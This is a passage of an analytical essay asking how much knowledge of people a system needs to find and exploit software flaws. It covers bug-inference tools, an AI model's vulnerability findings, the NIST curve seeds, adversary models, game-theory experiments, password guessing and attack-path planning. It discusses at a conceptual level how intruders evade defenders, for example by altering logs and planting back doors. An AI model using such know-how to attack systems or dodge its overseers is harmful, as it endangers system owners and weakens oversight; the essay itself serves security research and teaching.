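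The code works here only if no real slice number equals the marker. This held in practice for years because ordinary video uses a handful of slices per frame. Carlini and colleagues trace the marker to 2003 and say that a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned a harmless bug into a vulnerability. It is hard to say whose assumption this was. The marker did no damage when it was chosen, and whoever reorganised the code may never have looked at it. Possibly nobody ever thought that a frame contains fewer than 65,536 slices, in which case an attacker would have no such thought to reconstruct.

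Thinking about other people can even hinder the search for flaws. Discussing a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, Carlini and colleagues note that searchers are tempted to skip important files because they assume someone has already checked them. For FreeBSD, that assumption was wrong. A searcher with limited time still has to start somewhere, and knowing where programmers tend to make mistakes would help. In Anthropic's set-up, the model first ranked each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. But the examples of files that deserve a 5 are ones that interpret raw data from the internet or check who a user is, and a searcher can recognise both from the code.

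### Beliefs that a program can infer

In 2001 Engler, Chen and colleagues at Stanford described, in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, a way to look for bugs using only beliefs inferred from the code. A tool can't find violations of a rule it hasn't been given. Most of the rules in an operating system such as Linux grew out of the uncoordinated work of hundreds or thousands of developers, and almost nobody wrote them down. The group therefore looked for contradictions between the inferred beliefs, much as a listener who hears two witnesses contradict each other can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the truth.

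Some beliefs follow directly from the code, and Engler and colleagues call these MUST beliefs. In one example from Linux, the code tests whether a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) is null, meaning that it holds no valid address. If it is null, the code prints an error message that includes a detail fetched through the same pointer. Fetching the detail implies that the pointer isn't null, which contradicts the result of the test. The checker tracks the possible values of each pointer as it moves through the code, and reports any action that conflicts with those values.

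Other patterns might be coincidences, so they yield only MAY beliefs. If a call to one function usually comes before a call to another, the programmer may believe that the two belong together. The checker first treats every such pattern as a rule. It then ranks the violations by a score:

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number where the code follows it, and p₀ is the share expected to follow it, which the group usually set at 0.9. The score is how many standard deviations the observed share lies above the expected one. A pattern that holds in 999 places out of 1,000 scores about 10.4, so the single exception goes near the top of the list. A pattern that holds in three places out of four scores −1. A person reads down the list and stops when too many reports are false alarms.

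The group ran its checkers on versions of Linux and OpenBSD:

| What the checker looked for | Errors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory or pointless tests for null pointers | 205 | 40 |
| Addresses from users treated as both dangerous and safe | 35 | 19, not counting one early Linux version |
| Results used without the usual check for failure | 195 | 37 |
| Memory used after the program had given it up | 23 | 11 |
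| A call missing its usual partner, such as lock without unlock | 23 | 11 |

The 35 errors in the second row were all security holes. An operating system must not directly use an address that a user's program supplies, because a malicious user could supply one that crashes the machine or gives them control of it. The system has to copy the data through special routines. When the code sends an address through such a routine in one place and uses it directly in another, one of the two must be wrong. The checker could also compare different pieces of code that did the same job. In one comparison, 55 routines treated an address as dangerous and two used it directly, both in error.

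Engler and colleagues describe what programmers believe, but their checker attaches its sets of beliefs to pointers and locks. It doesn't record who wrote each line, and two contradictory lines may well have different authors. The checker would report the same errors if a code generator with no mind had produced the same text. "Belief" is shorthand for a condition that a piece of code needs, together with the guess that the author would not have written the code otherwise.

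That guess does rest on some knowledge of people, since setting p₀ at 0.9 assumes that programmers are usually right. The checkers also use what the group calls latent specifications, features that programmers put into code to tell one another what they mean. Function names are the simplest. When looking for functions that belong together, the tool favours names containing "lock", "unlock", "acquire" or "release". It also uses the names of certain variables to recognise code that is allowed to break the usual rule about users' addresses. If somebody replaced every name with random letters, the test for contradictory null pointers would work as before, but the search for pairs would lose much of the information that guides it.

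Even a tool that expects "unlock" to follow "lock" might count as a human model under the broad definition, since it can predict a little of what programmers will write. The definition would then cover software that no one would worry about, because nobody could use a table of function pairs to win over an auditor. Later work inferred more from the same kind of evidence. *From Uncertainty to Belief* (Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues, 2006) used factor graphs, which combine many uncertain clues into probabilities, to infer specifications directly from programs.

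A checker that looks for contradictions can find a mistake only when the code is inconsistent. In the camera shop, the server might use the price from the customer's form for the order page, the invoice and the receipt. The code would then be consistent, and the checker would find nothing wrong.

### How people look for flaws

Human experts may have an outlook that these tools lack. In his 2008 essay *The Security Mindset*, the security writer Bruce Schneier described it as thinking about how to make things fail, where engineers think about how to make them work. He and a friend had opened a toy ant farm, which came with a card for ordering the ants by post. The friend was surprised that anyone would post live ants. Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address a stranger wrote on the card.

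Schneier noticed that the ordering system serves its purpose only if people give their own address, which is clear from the card. The company may have considered pranks and decided they were too rare to matter, but a prankster could still have ants sent to someone else. Seeing why anyone would want to do this takes some knowledge of people, because it depends on realising that most people don't want ants they didn't order. Schneier also describes the mindset as thinking like an attacker. This involves imagining the attacker's mind, not the designer's, and an actual attacker doesn't need to imagine it.

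In a study published in 2018 and included in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Votipka and his colleagues interviewed 25 people who look for vulnerabilities, both software testers and independent hackers. The experts and non-experts followed the same process, but the experts had met a greater variety of security problems, and this experience guided their searches. Votipka concludes that exposure to vulnerabilities and a deep understanding of them are essential for finding more. He also discusses the influence of knowledge of the underlying system, motivation, and access to the development process. This access is the most social influence, since a tester can ask a colleague what a function is for and an outside attacker usually cannot.

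A second study, published in 2020, observed 16 reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its original source code. They began with an overview of the program, then scanned its parts for interesting features, and finally experimented on the few places that seemed to matter. They mostly read the program in the first two phases and mostly ran it in the last. Votipka classifies what they did as forming hypotheses, asking questions and noticing "beacons", recognisable features that hint at what a piece of code does. This resembles a scientist's work with an unfamiliar instrument more than a profiler's work. However, the studies relied on people's accounts of their own thinking, and an expert with a good feel for how programmers go wrong might use it without knowing.

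There is some reason to think such a feel would be useful. In another part of the thesis, Votipka examined entries to a secure programming competition and sorted the flaws by apparent cause. Some developers had left out a protection, some had misunderstood a security concept, and some had made a simple mistake. He found that developers struggled with complex security concepts and did not recognise how subtle decisions could create vulnerabilities. Someone who knows which concepts confuse developers can start by searching the code that depends on them.

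This suggests a weaker version of the argument from assumptions, in which modelling minds speeds up the search for flaws but isn't necessary. That is probably true of human searchers. But much of the knowledge involved can also be stated as a claim about code. A searcher who believes "programmers misunderstand encryption" would look in the same files as one who believes "home-made encryption code is often wrong", and somebody could learn the second from a large enough collection of past bugs without forming a view about programmers.

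### Reading a purpose from an object

Flaws that defeat a program's purpose are harder for this view to explain, since a purpose seems like something only a mind can have. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts its behavior from its materials and the laws of physics. Someone taking the *design stance* expects it to do what it is designed to do, which is how anyone can predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats it as an agent and expects it to act sensibly given its beliefs and desires.

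The design stance works only while the object works. When the alarm clock breaks, its user has to open it and look at the parts. An attacker needs predictions from both the design and the code at once, because a vulnerability is a place where the code will behave differently from what the design leads people to expect. In the previous section's terms, one prediction is based on the intended machine and the other on the computer's real states. Neither requires taking the intentional stance towards the designer.

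Dennett's 1990 essay *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts* goes further and denies that the maker is the final authority on what an object is for. He discusses the Antikythera mechanism, a set of bronze gears that divers found in an ancient shipwreck. Scholars had no account from its maker, but its gear ratios would have made it good at showing the movements of the planets, so they concluded that this was its purpose. Anyone reading a program can also ask what it would be well suited to do.

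Many philosophers reject this view of artefacts. They hold that an object has its purpose because its maker intended it to, so a stone shaped by accident into a perfect axe is still only a stone. An attacker doesn't need to settle this disagreement, because what gives a thing its purpose is a separate question from how somebody discovers it. For example, a coin is worth a pound only because people accept it as one, but a shopkeeper can tell its value by looking at it.

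The scholars in Dennett's example could see what the gears were good for because they knew that the ancients cared about the planets. The gears could also have served as a paperweight, and a reader with no idea of what human beings want could describe every ratio correctly without knowing which of the object's many possible uses mattered. Inferring an object's purpose therefore takes some knowledge of what people generally want, though it does not require reading the designer's mind.

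### Code that does what its author wrote

This knowledge matters most for logic bugs, which Carlini and colleagues define as gaps between what code does and what its specification or security model requires. The program does nothing that is forbidden in itself, such as reading the tenth item in a list of five, so fuzzers have trouble finding these bugs. Suspected logic bugs are also harder to check than memory errors, because Carlini and colleagues had a tool that detects illegal memory access almost perfectly but have no equivalent for logic.

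They report that Claude Mythos Preview could reliably tell what code was meant to do from what it did. For example, it could recognise that a login function exists to let in only authorised users, even when the function contained a way to bypass this restriction. It found ways for a stranger to become an administrator, and ways to log in to an account without the password or the second check. To see that these are flaws, a searcher has to know what a login is for. This is knowledge about a human practice, but it is the same for nearly every login and can be stated in one sentence, without any information about the person who wrote the particular login.

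In another of the model's findings, the code did what its developer intended but worked against the system's purpose. Linux, like other systems, hides its core's location in memory from ordinary programs, so that an attacker who can overwrite memory does not know where to aim. The model found a place where the core reveals one of its own addresses. According to Carlini and colleagues, this was deliberate, so a searcher who asked only what the developer had in mind would have found nothing wrong. It is a flaw because it defeats a defence that the rest of the system relies on, and a searcher can establish this by comparing one part of the system with another.

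Other cases need more local knowledge. Suppose the camera shop offers ten per cent off to new customers, and its code allows the discount once per account. A customer opens a second account and gets the discount again. The code has worked as written, so whether this is a vulnerability depends on what the shop wants. One owner might regard it as theft, while another might be glad of the sale and build the cost into the price. Nothing in the program shows which view the owner takes, but the terms and conditions or a conversation with the owner might.

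The argument from assumptions is therefore partly right about logic bugs. To recognise them, a searcher needs to know what somebody wants the program to do, and more specific rules require more specific knowledge. But that person is often someone other than the programmer, such as the shop's owner, a user, or whoever wrote the standard that the program follows. The searcher needs to know what this person wants, but not how they think or could be misled.

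### The seeds and the joke that never was

A puzzle in cryptography shows how a guess about one person can mislead searchers. ECDSA is a widely used standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It relies on mathematical objects called elliptic curves, and in 2000 NIST published a set of recommended ones. Each came with a seed, a number that a fixed procedure scrambles to produce part of the curve's definition. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from.

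Two theories arose about how people at the NSA had chosen the seeds. One was that the agency had tried seeds until it got curves with a weakness that only it knew about. The other was that Jerry Solinas, a long-serving NSA employee, had produced the seeds by scrambling a joke. A recollection that Anthropic quotes suggests the joke was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither Solinas nor the colleague who wrote the code could remember the details. Solinas died in early 2023, and later that year the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward of $12,288 for the answer. His *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* described the task as a historical password-cracking challenge, which it would have been if the story were true, because searchers would have had to guess the wording, the punctuation and whatever counter Solinas had added.

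In October 2026 a group at Anthropic gave the problem to an internal version of Claude. According to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026), the group did not mention the theory about the joke, and the model found the answer in under half an hour. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator available on many computers, rather than from a sentence, and the generator had been started from the time on the clock.

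Valsorda (2026) describes the method in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. The program gave the generator the current time in seconds and took twenty bytes of output as a candidate seed. If the candidate did not yield a valid curve, the program took the next twenty bytes. For P-256, one of the NIST curves, the time was 01:52:34 Universal Time on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd candidate. Valsorda wrote his own version of the program to confirm the result. The theory is easy to test because a computer can try all of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, and a match on a twenty-byte number would not happen by chance.

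The answer also addressed the theory that the NSA had deliberately planted a weakness. One proposed way of doing so needed about 70 bits of freedom in the choice of seed, or roughly 2⁷⁰ possible seeds. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA had picked freely among all the seconds in 1997 and 1998, and among the first 16 suitable candidates for each, it would have had barely 30 bits. That is about a trillion times too few seeds, a conclusion that doesn't depend on any view of the agency's motives.

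The successful theory did depend on one fact about people, that programmers in the 1990s often seeded a standard generator from the clock. But this is a general habit, and a searcher could also have reached the theory by trying the available generators one at a time. The joke depended on one man's sense of humour, and the evidence for it was a memory that turned out to be wrong. The case is weaker as evidence about the model, because the story of the joke had been discussed in public for years and may well have been in its training data.

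If the recollection had been accurate, studying the curves would not have revealed the sentence, because the scrambling procedure is very hard to reverse. Somebody would have had to guess what Solinas found funny. How much a searcher needs to know about a person depends on how much that person's own choices shaped the thing being examined. Someone's decisions or mistakes may still have affected the seeds a little. About half of the candidates that passed every known test never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda has found no good explanation. The cause could be a bug in the 1997 software or a further test that nobody recorded.

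## Adversary models: limits on power, rational opponents and real people

Attackers and defenders often face someone who can notice what they are doing and respond, whereas the NIST seeds stayed the same however long people searched for their origin. They therefore need an *adversary model*, a representation of an opponent. People in security use the term for three things: a limit on what the opponent can do, a rational player pursuing a goal, or a person who has habits and makes mistakes. An AI system could have an excellent model of one kind and lack the others, so it matters which kind an attack requires.

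### Three ways to represent an opponent

In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao proposed the best-known limit on an opponent's powers, for use in checking protocols. A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, such as the one two computers use to agree on a secret key. The Dolev–Yao attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, alter and invent messages, but cannot decrypt a message without the key. The model does not cover what the attacker wants or is likely to try.

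This is enough to find real attacks. In a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978, Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, Bob returns her number with one of his own, and Alice sends Bob's number back. They encrypt each message so that only the intended recipient can read it. In 1995 Gavin Lowe found an attack that works if Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest participant, Mallory. Mallory re-encrypts Alice's opening message for Bob, forwards Bob's reply, which only Alice can read, and receives Bob's number when she answers. Mallory then sends the number to Bob, who believes he is talking to Alice. Lowe later showed that a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events, could find the attack by itself. Nobody had to predict that Alice would talk to Mallory, because the program tries everything the protocol allows.

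Cryptographers also define attackers by their powers. *Validating Computer Security Methods* (Roque, 2017) gives as examples an attacker who sees encrypted messages, one who sees some messages alongside their encrypted versions, and one with access to a version of the encryption system. A proof against such an attacker covers everyone with the same powers, however clever, as Dullien's proof for the toy server did. To learn such a model, a system needs the protocol's rules and a list of permitted actions, but no records of human behaviour.

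An attacker could describe a defender in the same way, for instance as someone who sees all traffic on a network but cannot read the encrypted part. But limits on power are less useful to attackers. It makes sense for a defender to assume the worst, because they want a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker does, but an intruder who assumed that the defender watches everything and reacts at once would never attempt an attack.

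A rational player has goals as well as powers. Katz (2019), in *Adversarial Thinking*, describes a course for security students that uses a naval battle from 1943 as an example. A Japanese fleet could sail north or south of an island, and the Allied general George Kenney could search on either side. Their choices together determined how many days he would have to bomb the fleet:

| | Fleet sails north | Fleet sails south |
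|---|---|---|
| Kenney searches north | 2 days | 2 days |
| Kenney searches south | 1 day | 3 days |

Sailing north never exposes the fleet to more bombing than sailing south, and exposes it to less if Kenney searches in the south. Kenney can therefore expect the fleet to go north, and should search there. He needs to know the fleet's options and that its commander wants to avoid bombs, but not the commander's temperament or past decisions. A system could learn to reason like this from the rules of a game and a way of scoring the results.

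Modelling a person with habits and errors requires observations of people, though these need not include anything they wrote. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) discusses an early example by Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT who offered his help with air defence in 1940. An anti-aircraft shell took up to 20 seconds to arrive, so a gunner had to aim at where the plane was going to be. Wiener built a machine that took a radar track of the plane's recent movements, described them statistically and predicted the next ones. It treated the pilot and plane as one object, and did not distinguish the effects of a nervous pilot from those of an unstable wing.

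Wiener's machine never predicted more than a couple of seconds ahead, which was too short to be useful in the war, but officials who saw it found the predictions uncanny. Wiener found that he could not predict one pilot very well from another's data. His machine would count as a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's broad sense, although it contained no psychology and started each encounter with no data. Keeping human writing out of a system's training would not stop the system from building a model like this once it could watch somebody act.

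### Nature and the opponent who responds

In a passage that Roque quotes, Wiener later contrasted a research physicist with a warrior or a game player. The physicist can take as long as necessary over an experiment because nature, unlike an opponent, will not discover the physicist's methods and change its policy. Wiener called the resistance of nature the Augustinian devil, after an old view of evil as a mere absence of order. He called the opponent who bluffs and changes tactics the Manichean devil, after another old view of evil as an active force.

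The historian of science Peter Galison applied this contrast to whole fields of study. According to Roque, Galison counted computer security among the Manichean sciences, along with game theory, control theory and military operations research. He presented the idea to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, for its 2010 report on the science of cybersecurity. In the interview with Najafi, Galison describes the Augustinian enemy as one who may calculate but cannot change the rules.

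Galison's classification is too coarse for hacking, because the same person may study a program that cannot react in the morning and face a *responding opponent* in the afternoon. A responding opponent is a defender who observes the attacker and changes the system or their own behaviour. Roque classifies methods instead of whole fields, and uses a decision tree to do it. The tree begins with whether an adversary could deliberately make the method fail. The second question depends on the answer:

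| Could an adversary deliberately defeat the method? | Second question | Answer | Classification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Is the method part of an effort to disrupt that adversary's mission? | Yes | Adversary interactive | A contest in which teams defend their own servers and attack each other's |
| Yes | Same | No | Adversary present | Encrypting messages against eavesdroppers |
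| No | Is the subject itself a conflict? | Yes | Adversary modelling | An ecologist's study of lynxes and hares |
| No | Same | No | Non-adversarial | Chemistry |

The adversary need not be human. In one of Roque's examples, a botanist works in a wildlife park where there are floods and tigers. The botanist can stay close to high ground in case of floods, and close to a safe truck in case of tigers. A flood will not adapt to this precaution, but a tiger may learn to creep between the botanist and the truck. The tiger can defeat the botanist's method on purpose without caring about botany, so the botanist needs strategic knowledge to survive.

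Someone looking for flaws in a program they have downloaded to their own computer has a fixed target, like Dullien's server, so no adversary can defeat the method. They are studying software rather than a conflict, so the work is non-adversarial, like chemistry. This can change if the developer scrambled the code beforehand to hinder anyone studying it, because an adversary is then present, even though that adversary acted entirely in advance. It can also change if the searcher plans to use the flaw against other people's computers, because the developer may find it first and send out a repair. Roque says that a classification holds only for a stated perspective and scope, and in this second case the scope has grown from one copy of the program to an attack.

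The classification can change by the hour for someone inside a watched network. Roque describes an intruder who installs a keylogger, a program that records what a user types. At first the intruder assumes that the network's administrator keeps logs and scans files, and the administrator assumes that intruders exist. Each takes precautions against a general kind of opponent, so both sides' methods are adversary present. The administrator then finds the keylogger and begins to watch this particular intruder. The administrator's methods are now adversary interactive, while the intruder's are still adversary present. When the intruder notices that the keylogger is gone and plans a response, the intruder's methods become interactive too.

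Roque's tree shows when an opponent matters, but not which kind of model an attacker needs. An intruder guarding against administrators in general may need only a list of what administrators can see. Once the intruder and a particular administrator are reacting to each other, the intruder wants to predict what that administrator will do next. A rational-player model offers one forecast, but a forecast based on the administrator's habits may be better.

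### Four boxes in a row

The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* describes a simple game that can measure the difference, drawing on experiments that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1999. Four boxes sit in a row, the second marked B and the others A. A hider puts money in one box, and a seeker gets one chance to find it.

Let hᵢ be the chance that the hider uses box i, and sᵢ the chance that the seeker opens it. The seeker's chance of winning is

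s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + s₃h₃ + s₄h₄

A seeker who picks at random, with a chance of ¼ for each box, wins a quarter of the time whatever the hider does, because the hider's four probabilities, the values of h, add up to 1. A hider who picks at random in the same way limits any seeker to a quarter. When both do this, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. If both players were rational, the seeker would therefore win 25 per cent of the time.

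Real seekers win 33 per cent of games, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance with four boxes. *Invitation to Cybersecurity* reports that 45 per cent of hiders and 54 per cent of seekers choose the third box, while 22 per cent of hiders and 11 per cent of seekers choose the rightmost. Seekers win about 27 per cent of games at these two boxes (0.54 × 0.45 + 0.11 × 0.22) and the rest at the other two. The seekers had not studied the hiders. They probably did better than chance because the same box appeals to both groups. A system with no human tastes would lack this advantage.

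A seeker who knows the hiders' record can do better still by always opening the third box, which wins 45 per cent of the time. The human model therefore raises the seeker's win rate by 20 percentage points over equilibrium play. In general, the gain is the most popular box's share minus a quarter, so it falls to zero if hiders choose uniformly at random.

Crawford and Iriberri's *Fatal attraction* explains such results with "level-k" reasoning. A level-0 player does the obvious thing, a level-1 player responds to level 0, and so on. Here box B is the obvious choice. The third box is the next step, since people shown a row tend to avoid the ends, and the rightmost box is the step after that. Economists still disagree about this explanation, but the seeker needs only a count of past choices.

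Unlike the random strategy, the count can be exploited. A hider who realises that the seeker always opens the third box will use another one, and the seeker will then win nothing. People do notice such patterns. In *Recursive Adversarial Reasoning in the Rock, Paper, Scissors Game*, Brockbank and Vul had pairs of people play 300 rounds and found strong evidence that players exploited regularities in their opponents' choices. A system that had never seen a human before could also learn such regularities during play, if it had enough rounds and its opponent didn't catch on.

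In hide-and-seek, someone who treats people as perfectly rational gives up possible winnings but never falls below 25 per cent. The same mistake does more harm in other games. In one that Katz's students played, everyone names a whole number from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody should name more than 67, since the average can't exceed 100. If everyone sees this, nobody should name more than 45, and repeating the reasoning leads to 1. Real people stop after a step or two. If the class average is 36, a guess of 24 wins and the perfectly rational player, who guessed 1, loses.

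Researchers have built such habits into models of security. Abdallah, Woods and colleagues (2020), in *BASCPS*, model defenders who divide a budget between connected systems and have human biases, unlike the usual rational defenders. Hamman (2016), in *Improving the Cybersecurity of Cyber-Physical Systems Through Behavioral Game Theory*, wrote a program that uses level-k reasoning to anticipate where people will attack and decide where to put scarce protection. An experiment with human subjects supported the method. The program models people with a few rules about how many steps ahead they think, which an engineer can write by hand.

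### Passwords as hiding places

A password works like the money in the boxes, but with far more boxes. If the password is random, as in Dullien's theorem, knowing the user doesn't help, and g guesses among N possibilities succeed with probability g/N. For eight lower-case letters, N is about 209 billion. If a person picks the password, an attacker who guesses the g most popular choices succeeds with probability equal to their combined share, which can be far higher than g/N.

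In 2009 an intruder stole about 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made applications for social networks. The most common was 123456, which nearly one user in a hundred had chosen. Someone who tried it on 1,000 of the accounts could expect to get into about nine. If every password had been eight random lowercase letters, the chance of getting into any of the 1,000 accounts with one guess at each would have been about 1 in 209 million.

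The attacker's whole advantage comes from data about people, but that data is only a list of passwords in order of popularity. A program can work down the list without representing why people choose 123456. Such lists are a standard part of security toolkits, so a developer who removed every psychology book from a system's training data might still leave in this model of human behaviour.

Guessing a particular person's password may require personal information, such as their dog's name or an old password from another site. An attacker who gets in through a flaw in the login code doesn't need this information, and it doesn't help in guessing random passwords generated by a password manager.

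### Learning strategy without people

A system can become very good at strategy without any data about humans. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and adjusts towards whatever wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with only the rules of Go. After three days of self-play it won 100 games out of 100 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

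Poker is closer to security than Go is, because poker players have information their opponents can't see. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus (2019) learned six-player poker from self-play, without records of human games, and beat elite professionals. It bluffed, and arithmetic can explain why without any psychology. Suppose the pot holds £100 and a player bets another £100 on the last round. The opponent has to pay £100 for a chance to win £200, and breaks even by calling if one such bet in three is a bluff. The opponent should always fold if the player bluffs less often than that, and always call if the player bluffs more often. If exactly one in three of these bets is a bluff, no opponent can exploit the player's bluffing.

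Self-play therefore produces a rational-player model, with the strengths and weaknesses of one. A program that taught itself hide-and-seek properly would learn to pick boxes at random. It would win 25 per cent of its games against people and miss the other 20 percentage points. Self-play also works better in some games than in others. In Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances, programs trained only against themselves excelled in a two-player version but did less well in the full seven-player game among players that had learned from humans, because they had developed conventions that the others did not share.

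As the computer scientist Fred Schneider pointed out in an editorial, game theory starts from a complete list of each player's possible actions, whereas much of the challenge in security is working out what those actions are. A program can't practise against a move that its simulator leaves out. The missing moves may be technical, such as an unknown flaw, or human, such as an administrator who unplugs the machine. Self-play can therefore supply strategic skill only for the part of an attack that somebody or something has already turned into a game.

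### Teaching students to think like hackers

Security teachers have tried to define the skill their students lack, and their definitions mix these kinds of knowledge. In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, Hamman and Hopkinson (2016) define adversarial thinking as the ability to embody hackers' technological capabilities, unconventional perspectives and strategic reasoning. They based the three parts on the psychologist Robert Sternberg's division of intelligence into analytical, creative and practical.

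Hamman and Hopkinson illustrate all three with an intruder Clifford Stoll described in 1988. The intruder knew Unix as well as a professional administrator did, which they count as technological capability. The text editor Gnu-Emacs let users send each other mail by moving files into one another's directories. The intruder showed an unconventional perspective by realising that the same feature could move a file into the system's own directory, where the computer would run it with full powers. The intruder also showed strategic reasoning by altering logs to avoid detection, installing back doors that would survive a repair, and searching people's emails for passwords.

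Only the last of these depended on other people's behaviour, since the Gnu-Emacs trick and the OpenBSD flaw worked regardless of what the developers were thinking. Hamman and Hopkinson also think that a hacker can have some of these abilities without the others. A hacker without technical expertise can't begin, one without creativity has to reuse known attacks, and one without strategic ability has little chance of escaping detection. If they are right, a system with technical expertise and creativity but no strategic ability would find and exploit flaws well but often get caught.

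Young and Krishnamurthi (2021), in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*, object to definitions of adversarial thinking built on "thinking like a hacker". Such definitions may be circular, because a hacker may in turn be defined as a person who thinks adversarially. They also suggest that being a hacker is a fixed trait, and are hard to turn into a test. Young and Krishnamurthi prefer to start from a definition in curriculum guidelines, which describes adversarial thinking as considering what an opposing force might do to prevent a desired result.

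Their own study followed an introductory computing course at Brown University that began with 122 students, most with little or no security training. The students answered questions such as how somebody might abuse the class discussion forum. They did fairly well, and could analyse systems whose technology they did not yet understand. This suggests that imagining misuse is partly separate from technical skill. However, the questions often concerned social harms such as biased algorithms, and the students were not carrying out attacks.

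In *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students*, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues (2017) tested security students before and after two hours of instruction in basic game theory. The students became better at anticipating the strategic actions of others. The improvement was statistically significant, but that does not establish that it was large or that it would carry over from a classroom test to a real network.

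Katz taught a longer version, lasting six and a quarter hours, to 21 students in 2019. The test concerned a company whose customer database grows from Monday to Friday and is empty again after each weekend. An insider may copy it on any one day. Each student had 100 hours to divide among the five daily logs, and each hour spent on a day's log added one percentage point to the chance of catching a theft on that day. Catching the thief earned 10 points, while missing a theft cost 1 point on Monday, 2 on Tuesday and so on up to 5 on Friday. Hamman's team had asked 33 computer science students to play the thief, and their choices determined the score:

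score = Σ aᵢ[10dᵢ − vᵢ(1 − dᵢ)]

Here aᵢ is the share of thieves who chose day i, dᵢ is the share of hours the student gave to that day, and vᵢ is the loss from missing a theft. Of the 19 students Katz compared, 16 scored higher after the course (p = 0.0012). Katz reports no class that took the test twice without the lessons, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

The scoring also shows which kind of adversary model the test rewards. The last column below shows how to divide the hours so that they work equally well against a theft on any day, which is the best defence against a perfectly rational thief.

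| Day | Cost of missing a theft | Thieves who chose it | Hours against a rational thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0% | 7 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 36% | 14 |
| Wednesday | 3 | 46% | 21 |
| Thursday | 4 | 18% | 27 |
| Friday | 5 | 0% | 31 |

This division scores about −0.28 whatever the thief does. A student who knew the thieves' actual choices would put all 100 hours on Wednesday and score 3.16. Converted to the exercise's scale from 0 to 100, the perfectly rational answer scores about 42.5 and the Wednesday answer scores 100. Splitting the hours evenly, without considering the thief, scores about 43. A student could therefore do well only by predicting how people would behave. The thieves avoided both ends of the week, much as hiders avoid the ends of a row of boxes. Katz's course included a lesson on how real players depart from perfect rationality, which may have helped more than the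 equilibrium theory.

The thieves were also students and had nothing to lose. An employee who had watched the auditors for a year and knew they went home early on Fridays might well choose the day none of the 33 picked.

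## Intrusion planning against defenders who respond

An intruder with working exploits still has to decide where to start, what to try next and when to stop. Some of these decisions amount to planning a route through a known network. Others resemble General Kenney's choice of where to search for the Japanese fleet, because defenders may notice the intruder and respond.

Researchers have built mathematical models of intrusions since the 1990s, mostly to help with *penetration testing*, in which friendly specialists attack an organisation's network to find its weaknesses. *Simulated Penetration Testing* (Hoffmann, 2015) surveys attempts to have a computer plan the whole attack. The simplest models it covers contain no uncertainty and the more realistic ones add it, but nearly all leave out the defender.

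### Finding a route through a known network

An *attack graph* maps the ways an attacker could move through a network. Its author breaks attacks into single actions and lists what each one requires and achieves. For example, an attacker who controls one machine might be able to take control of another if the first can connect to it and it runs a certain version of some program. A computer can chain such actions together and find combinations that nobody expected. Hoffmann contrasts this with attack trees, in which an expert writes down the known attacks and the computer only calculates their costs and probabilities.

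Classical planning is a branch of AI that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a known starting point to a goal. Core Security, a company that sells penetration-testing tools, has used it commercially since 2010. Its planner starts with a complete description of the network's connections and the software on each machine. It assumes that the network stays the same throughout the attack and that the attacker never loses a machine once it is gained. If there is one target and every action is a hop from one machine to the next, planning the attack amounts to finding the shortest path through the network, a problem for which Edsger Dijkstra published a fast method in 1959.

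This is technical knowledge, since the answer depends only on wiring and software. But an outside attacker would not have the complete description. Hoffmann points out that the company's own tool doesn't have it either, because individual users maintain their own machines. The tool scans the network first and gives the planner the most plausible configuration. If the planner finds no attack, the network may still be unsafe.

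Core Security's practitioners told Hoffmann that an ideal tool would find the attacks a real attacker would attempt. He concluded that the ultimate aim was to simulate a human hacker, which is much harder than finding an attack path. But only a defender needs such a simulation, because an AI system that carries out its own attack doesn't have to predict what a human attacker would do.

### Planning with incomplete knowledge

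In 2012 Hoffmann and two colleagues published a model of an attacker who does not know what is on each machine. The attacker starts with probabilities for the possible configurations and revises them after every scan and attempted exploit. A plan is then a rule for choosing the next action based on everything observed so far. This kind of model is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

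The calculations grow so fast that the group had to plan for each machine separately and combine the results. Nobody knew how to set the starting probabilities. Ideally, these probabilities would match what real hackers know before an attack, but Hoffmann thought the results of common scanning programs might be good enough.

A simpler model gives each exploit a fixed chance of success and ignores the reasons for it. This makes the calculations easier but introduces errors, such as treating repeated attempts as independent. If an exploit has a 30 per cent chance of working, then in the model an attacker who tries it ten times has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In reality, repeating the attempt is usually pointless because the machine either has the flaw or doesn't. Hoffmann corrects this by allowing each exploit only once per machine.

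The other error is to treat related machines as independent. Suppose an administrator set up two machines from the same template, and there is an even chance that the template contains a flaw. An attacker who gets into the first machine will certainly get into the second, so the chance of taking both is one half. The simpler model multiplies the two chances and gives a quarter.

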